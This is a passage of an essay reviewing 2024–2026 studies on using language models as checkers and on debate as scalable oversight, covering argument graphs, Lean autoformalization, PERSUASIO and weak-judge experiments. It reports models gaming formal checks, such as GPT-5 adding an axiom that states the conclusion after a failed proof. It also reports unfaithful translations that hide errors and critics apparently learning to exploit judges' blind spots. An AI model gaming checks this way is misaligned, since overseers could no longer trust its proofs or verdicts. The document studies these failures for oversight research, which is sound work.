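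*On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, October 2026) tested how well a model reviews argument graphs. Bąba and Chudziak took human-made graphs of 112 short texts and planted structural faults in them, such as a duplicate identifier or a circle of arguments that support one another. Gemini 3.7 Flash reviewed every graph three times and caught at least 93% of each kind of fault on all three attempts.

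However, the model objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and for about 6% of them it gave different verdicts on identical input. Some objections arose because it mistook a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it. An ordinary program finds the same faults without error in about a millisecond, while the model takes nearly three seconds. The planted faults were all structural, so the results do not show whether the model would notice a well-formed graph that misrepresents the text.

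Bąba and Chudziak propose checking the graph's structure with ordinary programs, then calculating the grounded extension, and leaving the remaining questions to models and people. The second step, which they have not yet built, would flag any graph whose main claim is rejected or undecided. It would catch the missed attack on B, which causes A to be rejected, but not the missed attack on C, which causes A to be accepted. It would also flag a faithful graph of a bad argument, so somebody would still have to compare the graph with the text.

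### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker such as Lean has the same limitation. It confirms that a theorem follows from its axioms, but a language model may have written both. A model that cannot derive a conclusion could declare it as an axiom and then prove it in one step. The false-pass bound for the formal statement would still be zero. The bound for the English claim depends on how often the translation turns a false claim into a provable statement, and nothing limits that rate if a dishonest proposer does the translating.

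In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (April 2026), Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut tested whether models do this. They gave 303 logic problems in English to two models from 2025, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Each problem had several premises and a conclusion. The model translated them into Lean, tried to prove or refute the conclusion, and answered "true", "false" or "uncertain".

In most runs, the model wrote the translation and the proof together. Sometimes it chose its own answer, and sometimes the researchers told it to prove a particular answer or report failure. In a third version, they also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. Even then, the models usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof, and Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. When the models chose freely, 94 to 98% of their "true" and "false" answers were right.

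Claude Opus 4.5 then examined 124 wrong answers and judged 29 of the translations unfaithful. These made up 17 of the 49 wrong answers given after the hint, and 12 of the other 75. The numbers are small, and the remaining 95 wrong answers are puzzling because a valid proof from a faithful translation should give the right answer. Possible causes include a faulty answer key, an ambiguous sentence or an error that Claude missed. Kim and colleagues found eight faulty problems, and a hand check of 50 of Claude's verdicts turned up six errors that Claude had missed. Unfaithful translations can also lead to right answers, which makes them harder to notice.

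In another set of runs, the model had to finish the translation first and then prove the theorem without changing the translation. GPT-5 still added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, often after a first attempt at a proof had failed. Claude classified 105 of these cases. In 59 of them, the new axiom stated the conclusion. The rest mostly brought in outside knowledge, invented facts or created a contradiction, from which anything follows. Comparing the two versions of the translation easily exposes such additions. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its translation, but its errors were in the first version, so this comparison cannot find them.

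GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 failed differently on a problem about the Olympics. One premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs an unstated premise that links medals won in a place to the event held there. GPT-5 kept the place and the event separate and failed to prove the conclusion. It then added the conclusion as an axiom, but still honestly answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered "true", but it had translated the premise as if it already mentioned the Olympics, which made the premise identical to the conclusion.

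On another problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. This reading appeared in the model's reasoning, but Claude still missed the error. As with the two senses of "safe", the formal statements were consistent with one another, so only a comparison with the English could reveal the change.

### What the remedies leave unchecked

A restricted vocabulary limits the translator to a list of defined terms. In the October study, a model had to choose statement types and proof standards from fixed lists, and it never departed from them. It could describe argumentation schemes in its own words, and 24 of the 112 graphs contained a label that was not a scheme. A fixed definition of "safe" would also make equivocation harder. But a permitted label can still be wrong, and a checker can still concede that a patch is safe after testing only an empty order.

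Another remedy is to translate the formal statement back into English and compare it with the original. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) describes Monty, a tool that does this when turning English statements about Java programs into executable tests. A language model writes several candidate translations, describes each one in English, and compares the description with the original clause by clause. Monty also runs the candidates on the program. If the best candidate that passes and the best one that fails both seem faithful, Monty shows the programmer a concrete case so that they can choose between the two.

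In a test on 416 statements with Qwen2.5-Coder, a fairly small model, 91.6% of the translations Monty returned were correct, compared with 75% of the model's first attempts. Stronger models gained less. On a smaller set, Claude Opus 4.8 improved only from 90.6% to 92.6%. A program that had the right answer stood in for the programmer, so these figures do not account for mistakes a real programmer might make.

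The comparison with the original is weak evidence on its own. A correct candidate scored higher than an incorrect one only about 66% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. One difficulty is that "positive" may mean "above zero" or "zero or above", and a model could use the word to describe either formula. A programmer who sees only the word would approve both, so it is better to ask about a concrete case, such as zero.

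Monty did much worse on statements that the researchers had made false. With GPT-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the share of correct translations fell from 92.8% to 61.3%. Liu and colleagues suggest that models tend to write statements that look valid. This is a serious problem for a checker, because if the translator quietly corrects a false claim, the checker can accept the corrected version and miss the original error.

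Independent translations can expose an error when they differ. Kim and colleagues ran their two-stage version three times, and each model gave the same answer every time on only about 70% of the larger set of problems. In one run, "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" became a statement about at least one person, and in another it became a statement about everyone.

Agreement is less informative than disagreement, especially between runs of the same model. Even different models may miss the same unstated premise or correct the same false claim. Pirozelli and colleagues saw their graphs vary between runs, and suggest generating several and choosing the most coherent. This could be a mistake for a checker, because the most coherent graph may be the one that repairs a bad argument.

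A person can also approve the graph before anyone calculates a verdict. In *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a language model can propose changes to the working argument, but a person must accept them before they take effect. In one demonstration, a researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients. The system finds 16 supporting statements and 4 opposing ones, but 12 of the 16 come from studies of mice, and a clinical trial found no benefit. None of the papers states the assumption that results in mice carry over to patients, so the system marks it as inferred. The researcher then limits the claim to mice.

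This works well for invented premises, because a person can see them on the screen and reject them, but missed attacks don't appear there. Twenty arguments allow 380 possible attacks between them, and few people would check them all. A reviewer with little time could start with the arguments that decide the verdict and ask what might defeat each one. In the three-argument dispute, it would have been enough to ask whether anything attacks B.

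## Persuasive arguments and correct verdicts

An exchange can reward the wrong thing even when the formal record matches what everybody said. A proposer can persuade its audience, win under the rules or be right, and each of these can happen without the other two. The table shows how this might happen in the warehouse dispute.

| What happens | Persuades onlookers | Wins under the rules | Is right |
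|---|---|---|---|
| The proposer explains the crash clearly but never answers the challenge about what else depends on the old behaviour. The onlookers don't notice, and the patch breaks the sales report. | yes | no | no |
| The checker runs short of time and concedes that the patch is safe. The onlookers think it gave in too early, and the patch breaks the sales report. | no | yes | no |
| The patch is safe, but the proposer misreads an old test log and retracts its claim. The onlookers think it was right to do so. | no | no | yes |

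The maintainer cares about the last column, but a debate usually rewards one of the other two. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this a fundamental tension in debate, because a debater gains by persuading the judge whether or not that helps the judge find the truth.

### Persuading and winning in PERSUASIO

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, August 2026) compared persuading with winning. The study's platform, PERSUASIO, runs Prakken's protocol on ordinary text, using a language model to label each sentence as one of six moves and update the commitment stores. The platform hosted 192 debates: 144 between models, 36 between a person and a model, and 12 between two people. All were about the trade-offs of UK government intervention in healthcare, immigration and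 welfare, with one side arguing from the left and the other from the right.

The 22 participants were 13 computer science students and nine model configurations. The researchers set up GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium in three ways each. In the base version, the model wrote its reply directly. In the multi-agent version, separate calls to the model worked out which replies were legal, wrote several candidates for each, and picked the most persuasive. The third version also looked up examples in a database of political arguments.

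To measure persuasiveness, Robinson and colleagues showed people two four-turn excerpts from different debates and asked which speaker had argued more persuasively. Seven people judged each of 1,386 pairs, which gave 9,702 judgements. Individuals often disagreed, but the overall ranking was nearly the same for left-leaning and right-leaning people, and for men and women.

Under the formal rules, a participant won if its opponent conceded the participant's opening claim or retracted its own opening claim. A debate with no winner after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes if a person was taking part, was a draw, and each side got half a win. Robinson and colleagues do not report how many debates were draws.

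They turned both sets of results into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each participant i a strength θᵢ. The probability that i beats j is e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ). The table shows the formal ranking, with strengths rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Formal rank | Participant | Formal strength | Persuasiveness rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human 10 | 1.000 | 15 |
| 2 | Mistral Medium, base | 0.817 | 8 |
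| 3 | Grok 3, multi-agent | 0.774 | 4 |
| 4 | GPT-4o, base | 0.760 | 3 |
| 5 | Mistral Medium, multi-agent with database | 0.747 | 6 |
| 6 | Human 2 | 0.737 | 14 |
| 7 | Human 8 | 0.705 | 12 |
| 8 | Mistral Medium, multi-agent | 0.701 | 7 |
| 9 | Human 5 | 0.701 | 13 |
| 10 | Human 9 | 0.699 | 22 |
| 11 | GPT-4o, multi-agent | 0.694 | 5 |
| 12 | Grok 3, base | 0.639 | 9 |
| 13 | GPT-4o, multi-agent with database | 0.616 | 1 |
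| 14 | Grok 3, multi-agent with database | 0.568 | 2 |
| 15–22 | Humans 12, 6, 13, 1, 11, 4, 7 and 3 | 0.546 to 0 | 20, 18, 16, 21, 17, 10, 11 and 19 |

All nine model configurations ranked above every human for persuasiveness. Under the formal rules, a student came first and the two most persuasive configurations came 13th and 14th. The least persuasive student came tenth, while the two most persuasive students came 20th and 21st. The two rankings put 88 of the 231 pairs of participants in opposite orders, compared with about 115 expected if the rankings were unrelated.

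Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models did substantially worse under the formal rules. That is true compared with persuasiveness, where every model configuration ranked above every student, but the models still did better than most of the students. Their average rank fell from 5th to 8th, while the students' average was about 14th. Across all 117 pairings of a model configuration with a student, the model ranked higher in 90.

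The formal ranking is also based on few debates with people. The students filled only 60 debating places in total, fewer than five each, so luck may have greatly affected any one student's rank. The base version of Mistral Medium, which ranked second, never debated a person. Robinson and colleagues did not test whether any of the differences were statistically significant.

### What a formal win measured

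Robinson and colleagues call the formal result "logical persuasiveness", but a win in PERSUASIO shows only that the other side gave in. Prakken's protocol can use unanswered attacks to determine which side is ahead. A PERSUASIO debate is decided only by a concession or a retraction, so a debater that never gives in cannot lose, however bad its arguments are. An agreeable model might concede to a weak argument and lose a debate it should have won.

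The models decided for themselves whether they had conceded or retracted. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that some models may concede more readily than others, and they suggest comparing the results with those of a neutral adjudicator. They also suggest that language models reason poorly because they write one word at a time without planning ahead, and because their training rewards fluency. The experiment doesn't separate this explanation from a difference in willingness to concede.

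Errors in labelling moves add more uncertainty. In a test on 60 sentences, the three models labelled about two thirds correctly. Their macro-F1, a score that gives each type of move equal weight and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.60 and 0.62. GPT-4o did best, so the researchers used it to label the human debaters' sentences. It often confused "why" with a neutral question, and its score rose to about 0.77 when they left "why" out of the test. A wrongly recorded concession can end a debate, unlike a confusion between two kinds of question.

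The models' lead in persuasiveness may partly reflect the students' inexperience. In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B took part in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters, winning 51.2% of them and ranking sixth out of 21. All these models are well behind current ones, so neither set of results is a good guide to how today's models would compare with people.

PERSUASIO cannot show how often the persuasive side or the winning side was right, because its topic has no agreed answer.

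### Keeping up a debate and recognising its structure

Keeping up a debate is also a different ability from analysing one. De Wynter and Yuan (2026) tested language models on both in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*. In the version released in July 2025, they gave GPT-4 Turbo the rules of DE, a dialogue model for educational debate based on Mackenzie's system. The players can assert, question, challenge or withdraw a statement, or demand that the other side resolve a contradiction. They can answer "Is it the case that P?" only with "P", "not P" or "no commitment".

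At first, GPT-4 Turbo sometimes questioned every statement its opponent made, much like the filibustering Prakken warned about. De Wynter and Yuan limited the number of questions and added rules for conceding. They then collected 28 debates between people and this model, 10 between people and ordinary ChatGPT, and 13 between two models. The human debaters chose their own topics, such as whether cats are better than dogs and whether the UK should legalise cannabis.

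The debates lasted about 11 turns on average, and people generally found them coherent. They rated their satisfaction at 3.8 out of 5 with the DE rules and 3.2 with ChatGPT. After debating the model with the rules, 11% (about three people) said they had changed their minds. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often the human debaters won, so it is unclear whether the rules made the model harder to beat.

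Four other models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, then marked whether the speaker of each argument in the transcripts had given reasons, whether those reasons were relevant, and whether the speaker had dealt with counterarguments. Five professional annotators did the same. De Wynter and Yuan measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On these questions, the annotators' agreement with one another was 0.86. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6, depending on the model and the question.

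The models also sometimes gave more points to one side's arguments and then named the other side as the winner. Their choice of winner matched their own points 55% of the time on average, compared with 73% for people. The annotators called 24% of the debates draws, but none of the models did so more than 4% of the time.

De Wynter and Yuan conclude that a model can argue persuasively without understanding the dialogue. Their evidence supports a somewhat narrower claim, because the models that analysed the debates had not taken part in them. Low agreement may also come from the wording of the instructions, and the annotators agreed only moderately on who had won. More recent models may do better. Still, a model's skill in debate is poor evidence that it can find a missing premise, so anyone who uses a model as a checker should test whether it can.

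De Wynter and Yuan also played audio versions of the debates to three groups of five listeners, using similar voices for both sides. Listeners who did not know AI was involved changed their position 62% of the time. The two groups that did know changed theirs 34% and 35% of the time. The arguments were the same, so if the difference holds up in larger groups, it must come from what the listeners believed about the speakers.

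Information about the audience can have a similar effect. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, a study of 900 people, the model debated with or without its opponent's demographic details. When it had them, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64.4% of the comparisons where the two were not equally persuasive. A proposer that knew the maintainer's background might present a patch more convincingly, but the patch would be no safer.

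### More persuasive debaters, more accurate judges

When both sides argue persuasively, their skill can nevertheless help a judge find the truth. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had models debate questions about a text that the judge could not see. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. Human judges were wrong after 12% of debates, compared with 22% of consultancies.

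Without an opponent, the effect can reverse. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias* (2025), describe an earlier finding that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Consultants in such experiments usually have to defend a wrong answer half the time, which exaggerates the danger of a model that chooses its own answer. But most people use these systems by deciding whether to accept a single model's answer, and Zhang and colleagues point out that this is a consultancy.

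Debates about a text the judge can't see may also help mainly because the debaters can quote it. A maintainer reviewing a patch can already see the code, so the debaters have to help in some other way.

Many experiments use free-form debate, in which the debaters make whatever arguments they like and the judge reads them all. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines how far this format can support supervision of AI systems. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested such debates without a hidden text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, each writing three messages of up to 100 words. The judges chose between the statements before and after reading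 the debate, and about half began with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

| Judge | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The human judges improved considerably after debate, but their score of 57.6% was still low, since guessing would have been right half the time. Their change after consultancy was small enough to be due to chance. Among the models, GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, though Claude Sonnet 4's decline could also be due to chance.

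Carro and colleagues also tried groups of judges. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion was less reliable. In panels of similar judges, minorities that started with the right answer gave it up more often than minorities that started with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels.

### One critique and a weak judge

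In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal studied tasks on which a program could check whether the judge was right. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out a rule from examples and apply it to a grid of coloured cells. A strong model proposed an answer and defended it. In the debates, a second copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree with the answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct.

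They scored the judges by macro-F1, which here is the average of a score for recognising correct answers and a score for recognising incorrect ones. In consultancy on the puzzles, Claude Opus 4.5 accepted every answer. Its accuracy was 60.8%, because 60.8% of the answers were correct, but its macro-F1 was only 0.378 because it caught no wrong answers.

The table compares debate with consultancy. Its last two columns show how often judges who reached a correct verdict had done some checking of their own, according to a review of the transcripts.

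| Debater and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
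| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs and made no significant difference to the other two. In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once it had a critique to read. Each pair met both conditions or neither, so five pairs are too few to show which matters more. Earlier, in February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako had found no meaningful benefit from debate with two other pairs of models.

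Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rebuttals, the judges in the three successful pairs gave the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not produce the same gain for the larger Qwen pair. One independent critique may therefore be enough for a single verdict. The experiment did not test whether rebuttals are useful in training.

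The size of the gain is less certain. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pair gained only 7.3 points instead of 14. A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a summary of the work, objected that macro-F1 is higher for judges who give a balanced mix of verdicts. If half the answers are right, a judge who accepts 90% of all answers at random has a macro-F1 of about 0.40, while one who accepts half at random has 0.50. Debate could therefore raise the score just by making judges reject more answers. But in the three successful pairs, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers without rejecting many more of the right ones, whereas random disagreement would have made them reject more of both.

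### A check instead of testimony

Two of the programming problems show what checking a critique involves. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues describe a task in which the solver must construct a tree, a branching network of n points, whose subtree sizes add up to s. A point's subtree consists of the point itself and everything below it. The total is smallest in a star, where every other point is directly below the root. The root's subtree then has n points and the other n − 1 subtrees have one each, so the total is 2n − 1.

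The proposer's program rejected a request only if the total, s, was less than n. Without a critic, the judge went through the sample cases, drew up a table of its checks and accepted the program. When a critic was included, it pointed out that s must be at least 2n − 1 and gave a case in which the program failed. The judge worked out the minimum itself, tried n = 3 and s = 3, where the total must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

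The other program gave the wrong answer when n was 0. The critic correctly identified this case, but the judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table crediting the program with a special rule for n = 0 that the program did not have. The judge confidently dismissed the objection, which it could have confirmed by following a few lines of code.

Elasky and colleagues therefore advise treating a critique as a claim to verify rather than testimony to weigh. In the warehouse dispute, "this patch looks unsafe to me" is testimony, while "run the monthly report after an empty order" gives a check to perform. If the report prints a wrong average, the critic's honesty doesn't matter. As with any test, a pass would be much weaker evidence that the patch is safe than a failure would be that it is faulty.

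To follow this advice, a checker must be able to carry out the check and interpret the result. People can fail at this too. In one of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, participants researched an AI system's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. It would have been safer to tell them, before they started looking, what result would count against an answer.

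Some critiques don't lead to a useful check. In pilot debates about mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps. A judge could therefore confirm a critic's claim that a step was wrong without learning whether the answer was wrong. Grading each step separately might help, but no similar remedy exists for disputes about values or faults that appear only after months of use. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, warn that on some questions both debaters' best arguments may be too complicated for the judge, leaving a stalemate. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics could expose hidden assumptions in research proposals but have not tested this.

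If the checker cannot verify a critique, it can only treat it as testimony, whose value depends on the critic's record. Suppose 30 of 100 patches are faulty, and a critic objects to 24 of those and to 7 of the 70 good ones. An objection raises the chance that a patch is faulty from 30% to 77%, and no objection lowers it to 9%. These figures can be calculated only if somebody knows which patches were faulty, and they apply only while the critic behaves as before. If a new reward led the critic to object to every patch, an objection would leave the chance at 30%.

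The critics in the May experiment were free to agree with the proposer, so their verdicts were informative even before anyone checked them. In the three successful pairs, the judges' scores were within three points of the critics', so a judge that copied the critic would have done about as well on these tasks. Checking should matter more when the critic is trying to mislead the judge, but no critic in this experiment had to defend a verdict it thought was wrong. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* gives some reason to expect problems after training, since its critics seemed to learn to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots considerably more easily than they learned to convince a judge of the true solution.
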